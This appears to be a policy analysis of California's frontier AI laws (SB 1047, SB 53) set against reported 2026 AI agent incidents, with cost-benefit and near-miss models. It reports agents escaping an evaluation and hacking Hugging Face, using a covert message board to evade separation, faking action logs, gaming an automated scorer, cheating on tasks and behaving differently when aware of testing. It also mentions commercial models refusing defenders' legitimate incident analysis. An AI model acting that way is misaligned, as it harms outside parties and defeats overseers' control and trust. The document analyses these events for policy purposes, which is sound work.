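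Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, good test results are weak evidence that the models will behave well in ordinary use.

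### Reported attempts to make biological weapons

Governor Gavin Newsom gave much less detail about the biological cases. In his executive order of 18 September, he cited "multiple instances of apparent attempts by individuals" to create bioweapons with AI products, but he did not name any person, product or date, or say how far anyone had got.

An attempt is evidence that somebody wanted a weapon and thought a model might help, but not that the model did help, which is what matters for marginal risk. We cannot tell from the order whether the people involved were novices or trained biologists, or whether a model told them anything they could not have found elsewhere.

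So far, the reports show only that some people will make such attempts. If a company found an attempt in its chat records, using the model may have made the person easier to catch than searching the scientific literature would have. But people who run an open model on their own computers leave no record with a developer, so the known attempts may come disproportionately from less careful people.

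### Were there dozens of incidents?

METR's president, Chris Painter, urged a U.S. Senate subcommittee on 30 September to ensure that policymakers have reliable information about what people had actually observed AI agents do (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) did not quite meet that standard when it referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms.

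The best-known list of dozens of incidents is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which contains 44 cases of agents clearly acting against a user's intention. METR first collected them for a report covering February and March 2026, before the July attacks. Eighteen came from METR's own capability evaluations, where agents typically misbehaved by cheating on a task, such as a programming exercise, not by hacking another company. Another 24 came from public documents, and two came from companies that asked to remain anonymous.

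After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found more cases of the kind the governor's office described. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. All four took place in cyber evaluations from the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

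| Record | Count | Did a model escape its test environment? | Did it break into outside systems? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on Hugging Face | One attack by about 700 agents | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Four incidents | No, a mistake left the internet open | Yes |
| AISI's test | 10 runs, 19 actions | No, the testers allowed internet access | It made serious attempts, with no evidence of harm |
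| METR's list | 44 incidents | The list covers misbehavior more broadly | The list covers misbehavior more broadly |

Only the Hugging Face attack clearly fits both parts of the governor's description. If an escape is not required, about six incidents fit, counting AISI's test as one. OpenAI also found a few accounts that its models had used during other evaluations, which raises the total slightly. The total reaches dozens only if one counts separate actions or includes METR's broader list. The governor's office may know of cases that companies have not published, but "several" would have been accurate based on the public record.

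More reported incidents would not necessarily mean more danger. Of the 24 public cases on METR's list, 21 came from Anthropic's documents and three from OpenAI's. This difference reflects how much each company publishes more than whose models behave worse. Anthropic found its first three intrusions by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find a fourth, from January 2026, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That search is reassuring about Anthropic, but METR could not rule out that other companies had missed or withheld much worse incidents.

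### METR's assessments of Anthropic

Counting past incidents cannot show whether current models could cause a catastrophe. METR addressed that question more directly in the autumn, when it reviewed a risk report Anthropic had written in August. The report concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low. A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called a similar risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

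METR's best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

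For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Skeptics of legislation can still point out that independent reviewers thought the current risk was low, while supporters can answer that a model's limited ability is not a safeguard, because every developer is working on making its models more capable.

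A second assessment, which METR published on 5 November, addressed how long that limit will last. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before. That claim is broader than METR's finding, because progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier work.

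The estimate is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. Progress that used to take twelve months would take six at double the pace, but about eleven at the low end of the range and four at the high end. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help competitors.

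In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Together, the assessments show that it is risky to assume a finding of low risk will last. If a model is safe mostly because it cannot do much damage, the finding no longer holds once a more capable model arrives, and METR's estimate suggests that this is happening sooner than it used to. The evidence would be much more reassuring if METR had attributed the low risk to safeguards, since a developer can carry a good safeguard over to its next model.

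### How the four skeptical arguments fare

The incidents mainly weaken the claim that no model can do what lawmakers fear. The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of autonomous cyberattack that SB 53 lists among its catastrophic risks, though on a far smaller scale. Agents got out of one company's test environment and into another company's production systems without an expert directing them. OpenAI wrote that capabilities it had previously called theoretical do apply in real-world settings. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI paused parts of the development of its next model, Astra, after the model crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold.

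Yann LeCun's argument holds up better than the blunt version because he had exempted software from his doubts about current AI. Nothing that happened in July brings an AI takeover much closer. The agents pursued a narrow goal and failed to reach it, and OpenAI shut them down once it understood what they were doing. METR noted in its list of earlier incidents that agents seemed far from able to keep a rogue copy of themselves running if people made a determined effort to stop it. The incidents also provide no evidence that a model can build a biological weapon.

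The incidents count against one reassurance from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that a company would quickly stop using a misbehaving system. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. It did not stop all work with the research model until 25 July, and by then the agents had attacked another company.

The marginal risk of misuse differs from that of accidents. The July attacks are weak evidence of how much a public chatbot would help a human hacker, because both tests used models in configurations that ordinary customers can't get. But the model itself started the attack on Hugging Face, and there was almost no chance that a person would have broken in that weekend to find out how a benchmark scored its answers. Nearly all the risk of that attack was therefore marginal, even though hackers already have good tools.

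The Hugging Face intrusion gave some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that defenders would benefit from AI too. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The leading commercial models refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish the company's investigators from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. A law that restricted open models might have left the company worse off, unless the commercial developers had made an exception for defenders.

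The argument that existing law already covers the harm looks weaker than it did in 2024. The statutes that Andreessen Horowitz cited are aimed at people who mean to attack, and no person meant to attack Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The remaining option is a civil claim for carelessness, which is less certain to succeed when the loss is purely economic. State officials also said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

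Existing institutions did respond, however. OpenAI announced its role in the attack the day after discovering it was involved, let outsiders investigate and published a technical report. On 18 August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, X-Risk Daily reported. Anthropic searched its records without waiting for a complaint. Skeptics can fairly say that this is how a responsible industry behaves. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, which made disclosure easier. Companies also cannot disclose incidents they have not noticed, and Anthropic did not find the January intrusion until seven months later.

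Skeptics can also point out that the testers had turned safeguards off. OpenAI maintains that the protections on its commercial products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) concluded that models were becoming more capable of complex cyber operations, particularly without those restrictions. This is a good reason not to infer that a customer's chatbot will hack strangers. It is less reassuring about developers, who routinely run their most capable models without such protections and may harm outsiders who never agreed to the test. A criminal who obtained a comparable open model could also remove its safeguards.

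The AI incidents of 2026 barely weaken the argument that nobody can estimate the odds of catastrophe. Nobody can calculate the probability of human extinction from a handful of incidents, several of which happened under conditions that may never recur. But the incidents provide a first set of cases for estimating smaller harms, if analysts use them carefully.

### What a near miss can show

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. AISI's incident was a near miss for the open-source project. The attack on Hugging Face was a real accident for the company and, at most, a near miss for a much larger accident.

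Suppose N incidents happen in a year and each has the same independent chance, q, of turning into a disaster. Then:

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is 1%, six incidents a year give about a 6% chance of at least one disaster that year, and sixty give about 45%. These values are illustrative, but they show why a rising number of harmless incidents can matter even if each one is unlikely to lead to disaster.

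Near misses help measure N but provide very little information about q. Models attacked outsiders in roughly six incidents, none of which became a disaster. Under the same assumptions, that record is compatible at the 95% confidence level with any q up to about 39%, because even at that value six incidents in a row would pass without a disaster 5% of the time. It is also compatible with a q of one in a million. The record is therefore too short for the absence of mass casualties to prove safety, or to show that only luck kept each incident from becoming a disaster.

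Learning about q requires asking what stopped each event from becoming worse. At Hugging Face, the agents' narrow aim limited the damage at least as much as the defenses did. The agents had administrator-level access and used it to look for clues about a test. With a more destructive aim, they could have done much more harm with the same access, although METR did not investigate whether they would have adopted such an aim. In AISI's case, an attentive maintainer kept the event from becoming worse. People will not catch every such attempt, and a more capable model may write more convincing messages.

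Investigators learn more from near misses in aviation than in AI, partly because conditions in aviation repeat. The same type of aircraft makes thousands of similar flights, so investigators can learn how often a fault occurs and how often the backup works. AI developers replace their models within months. A new model may raise q if it is more capable or lower q if it is better behaved, and engineers also change the defenses between models. Assuming that q is constant is therefore the weakest part of the calculation.

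Near misses are more useful for finding causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how aviation, healthcare and industry collect reports of accidents and near misses to find root causes and correct them. The 2026 incidents already have some causes in common. OpenAI and AISI both gave agents tasks that were impossible or seemed so, and the agents responded by breaking the rules. Monitoring at both organizations caught the behavior only after it had gone on for days. Because the two organizations used different models and tests, these problems are unlikely to be specific to one company's setup.

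Developers can act on those causes without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. AISI has tightened its controls on internet access and added monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and OpenAI has planned similar changes. Other developers could learn from these incidents only because the organizations involved published them. METR admitted that while drafting its report on OpenAI, it had worried that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting investigators in the future.

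## The costs of acting early and of waiting

Lawmakers who take the incidents of 2026 seriously still have to ask whether a particular law would prevent enough harm to justify its cost, and whether they would write a better one if they waited. A short calculation helps with both questions by separating disagreements about the danger from disagreements about the law. It can't settle either question, because nobody knows the right numbers to use.

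### A break-even calculation

A law is worth its cost in a given year if

p × r × H > C

where p is the chance of a disaster that year, r is the share of that chance the law removes, H is the harm the disaster would do, and C is what the law costs that year. Dividing C by r × H gives the break-even value of p, the chance of disaster above which the law is worth having.

Suppose a law costs $20 million a year and removes 10% of the risk of a disaster. The law breaks even when the chance of disaster is 20% a year if the disaster would do $1 billion in damage, or 0.2% a year if it would do $100 billion. The table gives the break-even chance for other values. All of these figures are illustrative.

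| Share of the risk the law removes | $1 billion disaster | $10 billion disaster | $100 billion disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Never worth it | 20% | 2% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.04% |

People who agree on the odds can therefore disagree about the law. Suppose two legislators both put the chance of disaster at 1% a year. One is thinking of a $1 billion cyberattack, so a law that removes a tenth of the risk prevents $1 million of expected harm a year and isn't worth $20 million. The other is thinking of an engineered pathogen that kills 10,000 people. If each death counts as a $10 million loss, the harm is $100 billion and the same law prevents $100 million of expected harm a year.

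They can also disagree about whether the law would work. A law that removes 1% of the risk of a $1 billion disaster prevents at most $10 million of harm a year, so it fails even if the disaster is certain. A law that removes none of the risk fails however likely or severe the disaster is. To justify a bill, its supporters therefore need evidence both that AI is dangerous and that the bill's audits, reports or shutdown rules would prevent some of the harm.

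Some opponents of SB 1047 thought r might even be negative. Newsom worried that the bill could create a false sense of security, which could make r negative if people who feel protected take fewer precautions. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) argued that the bill might leave Californians more vulnerable by stopping businesses from building AI that could protect against models from elsewhere.

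The cost is just as uncertain. Paperwork might cost a developer a few million dollars, but C also includes the value lost when useful products arrive late or never. If the true cost were $2 billion a year instead of $20 million, every break-even chance would be a hundred times higher. A law that removed a tenth of the risk of a $100 billion disaster would then be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of disaster were at least 20%. Much of the opposition to SB 1047 rested on a belief that its cost would be on this larger scale.

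The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 billion. Most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a large gamble, which is why they buy insurance. A legislature that shares this caution should tolerate a somewhat lower chance of disaster than the table gives.

### The value of learning more first

In June 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it was too early for the kind of regulation SB 1047 proposed, according to *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024). He wanted the industry to agree first on a "responsible scaling policy", a plan under which developers add safeguards as their models become more dangerous. Lawmakers could then have required something companies had already tried. In the formula's terms, Amodei hoped waiting would raise r and lower C.

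Suppose a law is equally likely to remove a tenth of the risk or to do nothing, and a one-year study would show which. The disaster would again cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. A law that works gains $80 million a year after its $20 million cost, while a useless one loses $20 million. Passing the law at once therefore gains $30 million on average in the first year, which lawmakers give up if they wait for the study.

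In return, they avoid getting stuck with a useless law. If such a law would stay in force for k years after the study exposed it, then on average

gain from acting now = $30 million − (k × $10 million)

Acting now is better only if the Legislature would repeal a useless law within three years of the study. If the study took two years, the break-even point would rise to six years. The example favors waiting because it assumes that the study produces a definite answer, which research on AI risk seldom does. It also assumes that lawmakers learn nothing from the law, although a disclosure law produces some of the evidence they would otherwise wait for.

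If the legislature waits for a warning sign, the state also goes without a law's protection during the months it takes to pass one and bring it into force. Suppose the yearly chance of the $100 billion disaster jumps to 10%. A law that cuts that risk by a tenth would then be worth $1 billion a year, or about $83 million a month, before subtracting its costs. An ordinary California bill introduced in December takes about thirteen months to come into force, so the state would lose about $1.1 billion of protection in that time.

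A law may not work fully on its first day. Newsom signed SB 813, the bill on independent verification organizations, in September 2026. His executive order that month gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria these organizations must meet. The organizations must then apply, win approval and find developers to assess.

If AI systems will soon start improving themselves, the risk of waiting grows quickly. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that some people thought this could happen as early as the summer of 2027. Mowshowitz endorsed SB 27, which would limit how fast developers can advance. He wrote in December that a year earlier he would not have endorsed such a bill, because he would have been too worried that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively, but that he now thought the risk had to be taken. His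 reasoning is consistent, but it depends heavily on his forecast.

### Who does the waiting?

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a related problem mathematically. A technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at the start. A developer can learn more by scaling the technology up or by letting time pass, but can never scale it back down. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator, but its interests differ from the public's because it may keep an outsized share of the gains or bear too little of the harm.

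They proved that an "adaptive speed limit" gives the best worst-case result, whatever the developer learns and however its interests differ from the public's in those ways. The limit caps how far the developer can scale up in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives, setting it at the level it would choose using only what it knows. A developer may still go slower so that it can stop if bad news arrives, and that caution benefits the public too.

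Regulators often announce a rule and later lose the will to apply it. Koh and Sanguanmoo found that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both has this worst-case guarantee and never gives a regulator reason to abandon it for a better one. They also found that the same kind of limit is still best when they extended the model to let researchers make a dangerous technology safer over time.

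In the model, the developer is the one who waits, and waiting is valuable because scaling up cannot be undone. If lawmakers wait while developers carry on, society learns mainly by building more powerful systems, and it gives up the option of not scaling up. An argument for caution about the technology is therefore different from an argument for caution about legislation, and may support legislating sooner.

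But the model has only one developer, so it leaves out the hardest problem for California, which is that a limit could send business to a rival in Texas or China. It also assumes that the regulator can measure how far a technology has scaled, work out the scaling path that best serves the regulator's own goals, and enforce the cap. A state that sets the limit too low could lose the benefits of AI without making the world much safer, since developers elsewhere could keep scaling.

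### Early rules that did damage

Bad rules can be hard to undo too. Repealing a statute takes the same votes and signature as passing one, and some people may have an interest in keeping it. Auditors earn fees from required audits, and a large company that has already paid for compliance may want smaller competitors to have to do the same. A developer that left California because of the law may not return after it is repealed. Lawmakers can limit the damage by giving a law an expiry date, but it will then lapse unless they renew it, even if the danger has grown.

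A fixed threshold can outlive its purpose. Andreessen Horowitz gave an example in its 2024 letter to Wiener. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers to certain countries, using a threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, pointed out that the restrictions would cover today's smartphones. A report for Congress still discussed the problem in May 2005.

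The example is weaker as evidence of damage. Ramaswamy wrote that the controls banned sales, but the report he cited describes a licensing system, and he named no company that lost business. He compared the old limit with an iPhone 14's 15.8 trillion operations per second, but that figure is for the phone's AI hardware and is not directly comparable with the old measure. Presidents also raised the limits repeatedly as computers improved. The example mainly shows that somebody has to keep a threshold up to date.

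Because SB 1047 had a $100 million test for the cost of training a model, cheaper computing would have taken models out of the bill. This weakens Ramaswamy's complaint that it was a "virtual certainty" the bill would soon cover many start-ups as computing got cheaper. His complaint was fairer for fine-tuned models, for which the bill had no cost test when he wrote, and it is fairer for SB 53, whose lighter duties depend on computation alone.

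His more recent example came from Europe. In the summer of 2024, Meta said it would not release a new multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) in the European Union, and Apple said it might hold back some AI features there. Both companies blamed European rules. In the letter that the House Science Committee Democrats published, Representative Zoe Lofgren cited Meta's decision as a reason to expect that companies might not release models in California.

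Europeans who wanted those products were worse off, and the episode shows that a company can withdraw a product from a place without moving its offices. If Meta would hold a model back from a market as large as the European Union, it might hold one back from California. But Apple's complaint was about a competition law for large technology companies, not a law against AI catastrophes. A company can also withhold a product partly to pressure regulators. The case is good evidence that uncertain rules can delay products, but it is little evidence of how burdensome a safety law like SB 1047 would have been.

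### The predictions of 2024

Google wrote that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to Local News Matters. Meta wrote that it would deter innovation in the state. The founders who signed Y Combinator's letter warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Andreessen Horowitz predicted a chilling effect on AI investment. Ramaswamy thought developers would probably build their products outside California to avoid the shutdown requirement.

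Meta also objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" (Washington Examiner, *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Critics feared that liability would discourage Meta from releasing its models, which would hurt the many start-ups that cannot afford to train their own (Understanding AI, *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*). Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's goals but wanted changes to avoid harming the open-source community. Their concern is more persuasive than a blanket objection because they were willing to accept some regulation.

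Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year.

Wiener replied that technology companies had said the same about California's 2018 privacy law. People had told legislators that "everyone was going to leave California", and the companies did not leave. This is a good reason to discount a threat the industry makes often. But a privacy law does not forbid a company from releasing its main product, so it is a poor guide to how developers would have reacted to SB 1047.

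Nobody can test these predictions about SB 1047 directly, because Newsom vetoed it. The nearest substitute is SB 53, a much weaker law without SB 1047's outside audits, shutdown requirement or ban on dangerous releases. SB 53 also does not make developers liable for harm that others do with their models, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* noted. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had traded away safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. Even if nothing bad followed SB 53, the opponents of SB 1047 could still have been right about the stronger bill.

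### What followed SB 53

Developers have said little publicly about what SB 53 costs them, so the best evidence is indirect. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. This suggests that OpenAI didn't find the existing duties crippling. But it made the request after its own models had attacked Hugging Face, which gave it an obvious reason to look cooperative. A rich company like OpenAI can also afford rules that a smaller rival can't.

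The law's heavier duties apply only to large developers, and the biggest of them have enormous budgets. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. If compliance cost it $20 million a year, as in the example above, that would be less than 0.02 percent of the amount it raised.

**Investment.** California companies raised much more money after Newsom signed the law. NVCA's *2026 Yearbook* (2026) reports that they raised $191.2 billion in venture capital in 2025, about 60% of the national total. By 20 August 2026, they had raised about $366 billion for the year, more than three times as much as companies in the other 49 states combined, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Fuel California's Record-Setting Investment Surge* (2026). That implies California's share had risen above 75%.

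OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the increase, with announced rounds totaling $217 billion. Without that money, California companies still raised about $149 billion, while companies in the other 49 states raised less than $122 billion. But the totals overstate how much new money investors committed. NVCA estimated that about 30% of AI investment in 2025 was circular, with large cloud companies funding AI developers that are also their customers. And $15 billion of Anthropic's largest round came from earlier commitments, according to PitchBook and NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026).

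If SB 53 had cost California 1% of its venture capital, or about $3.7 billion, the loss would not be visible in figures that nearly doubled in a year. The record is strong evidence against a collapse in investment, but it can't rule out a cost large enough to matter in the break-even calculation. Society would lose less than California, because investors would have put much of the money to use elsewhere.

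There is less evidence about ordinary start-ups. PitchBook and NVCA estimate that 5,674 American companies raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, putting the year on course for a record. But they also found that the share of deals going to the main hubs (the Bay Area, New York, Los Angeles and Boston) had fallen from its recent highs. Since two of the four hubs are in other states, California law is unlikely to be the main reason for the fall.

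Despite its warning about departures from California, Google was concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View in August 2026, and senior staff had moved there from London, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Google wanted to compete better with its two San Francisco rivals, so the move is evidence of how strongly AI companies attract one another. PitchBook and NVCA likewise think investment follows scarce AI talent, much of which lives in the Bay Area. A light disclosure law was unlikely to outweigh these attractions, though a ban on releasing models might.

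xAI is the closest thing to a departure among the leading developers. SpaceX, which is based in Texas, acquired it early in 2026. But Elon Musk, who controls both companies, had announced SpaceX's move from California in 2024, more than a year before SB 53 became law, and he had praised the stricter SB 1047.

Other companies and rich founders had reasons to leave that were unrelated to AI law. Texas passed California in 2026 as the state with the most Fortune 500 headquarters (Bolt, *This State Just Surpassed California to Become the New Capital*, 2026), but that list covers every industry. Proposition 40 would have taxed billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026 at 5% of their net worth. Someone with $10 billion could have avoided a $500 million tax by leaving in the three months after Newsom signed SB 53. Voters rejected the measure by 52.9% to 47.1% in the count Newsweek reported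 (*California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide*, 2026), but the vote was in November 2026, after anyone avoiding the tax would have had to leave.

Newsom drew a firmer conclusion than this record allows. In his September order, he cited California's 32 of the top 50 private AI companies and said the state's laws proved that regulation and growth are compatible. But most of the reasons those companies are in California, such as its universities, investors and skilled workers, are much older than SB 53. To measure the law's effect, we would need to know how many companies the state would have had without it.

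**Open models.** Stoica's forecast shows how easily people could have blamed a law for something it did not cause. Three of the six leading open models were already Chinese in August 2024. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, and by late 2026 the best open models were Chinese anyway. If he had signed the bill, its opponents could have cited that result as clear proof that it had destroyed America's lead.

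## What California's first frontier AI law caught and missed

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents escaped their developer's control and broke into another company's computers with nobody directing them, which was close to what the law's drafters had feared. A state official told legislators in August that the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. Lawmakers had narrowed the reporting rule shortly before they passed the bill, so they may have foreseen this kind of event and still left it out. If they did, the gap is weaker evidence that legislatures cannot write good rules for dangers they have not yet seen.

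### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk, do what they said they would, and report certain incidents to the state, but it sets no safety standard of its own. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, called this a "very light-touch approach".

Some duties apply to every frontier developer, including one that has only started training a model above the compute threshold. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers. Size is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company can count as large.

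**Published frameworks.** A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". It must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

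**Transparency reports.** Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report covers details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions where it can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

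**Internal use.** The transparency report applies only when a developer makes a model available to others. For models it uses itself, a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to OES. These summaries are confidential.

**Incident reports.** A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

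The law's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Protecting reports of danger matters because a dangerous decision may be legal. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

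A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. For a company that only just qualifies as large, that maximum is 0.2% of yearly revenue. Violations include failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow the company's own framework. Penalizing the last of these makes a company's published promises legally binding, which is probably the law's most original feature, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

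### The amendments of September 2025

Senator Scott Wiener told the committee that the final amendments followed intensive work with interested groups and the Newsom administration, according to CalMatters' transcript. The committee's analysis presents the amendments as a response to the bill's opponents.

| Provision | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories did not require actual harm | Those categories count only if harm results |
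| Independent audits | Yearly compliance checks would have begun in 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Models below the compute threshold | The bill covered some of them | Mostly outside the law |
| Power to update the definitions | The attorney general, by regulation | The Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to OES |
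| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| False or misleading statements | Banned | Banned, except for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Local rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks | No ban | Banned |

Lawmakers also excluded some risks from the definition of catastrophic risk, such as harm from information that the public could easily find elsewhere. Nor does a fall in a company's share price count as property damage.

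The committee noted that without protection for contractors, outside auditors and red-teamers (people hired to attack a company's own models) could not rely on the whistleblower rules. The job requirement also leaves out many employees. An engineer who noticed agents reaching the internet might not qualify, because assessing such risks was somebody else's job. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late changes had weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Wiener, however, told the committee that whistleblower protection also extended to smaller models.

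Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Labor unions, AI safety groups, the University of California and Anthropic supported it. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic said the bill would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did, and that without a law they might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. The letter supports the argument that voluntary promises are fragile, but also suggests the law would initially change little at the leading companies.

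The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said they would oppose it unless lawmakers made more changes. These three wrote that the bill should cover risky models whatever the size of the developer, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a small developer can build a powerful model. Their point was reasonable and supported a wider law, but lawmakers had just narrowed the bill by raising its revenue threshold fivefold in amendments meant to satisfy opponents.

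The three groups also objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted at least 60 days to correct violations and more flexibility on incident reports, since a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. The final bill partly addressed these concerns by tying the fine to the severity of the violation and letting a developer amend its report later.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the amended bill by 12 votes to 1, according to its *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025). Critics had noticed the change to the incident categories by the time the bill was awaiting Newsom's signature, when the San Francisco Public Press listed the weaker duty to report hacking among the law's main problems. The attack on Hugging Face came more than nine months later.

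### The attack and the four kinds of incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. One involves a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy of the model.

| Kind of incident | What makes it reportable | The attack on Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
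| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | On the usual reading, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No reported harm near that scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| Deception of the developer to defeat its controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to produce the deception | Open to argument |

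The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Both kinds of conduct are listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the damage was too small to meet the definition. The argument that the second category covers the attack anyway is weak. Its clause does not repeat the figures, so a lawyer might read it to cover any harm from a risk that could foreseeably have become catastrophic. But a risk of $1 billion in damage does not naturally "materialize" when the damage is far smaller.

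Under the law's loss-of-control category, one injured person would have been enough to require a report. As long as nobody was hurt, the agents could have taken over every server at Hugging Face without creating a duty to report under this category.

The fourth category, the only one that does not require harm, is harder to rule out. It first requires a model to use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The agents used a covert message board to get around OpenAI's attempt to keep them apart, and METR found that some had faked entries in the records of their actions. But METR also found that they were reasoning about how to fool the automated scorer, not people. Whether a scorer counts as a control or as monitoring is debatable.

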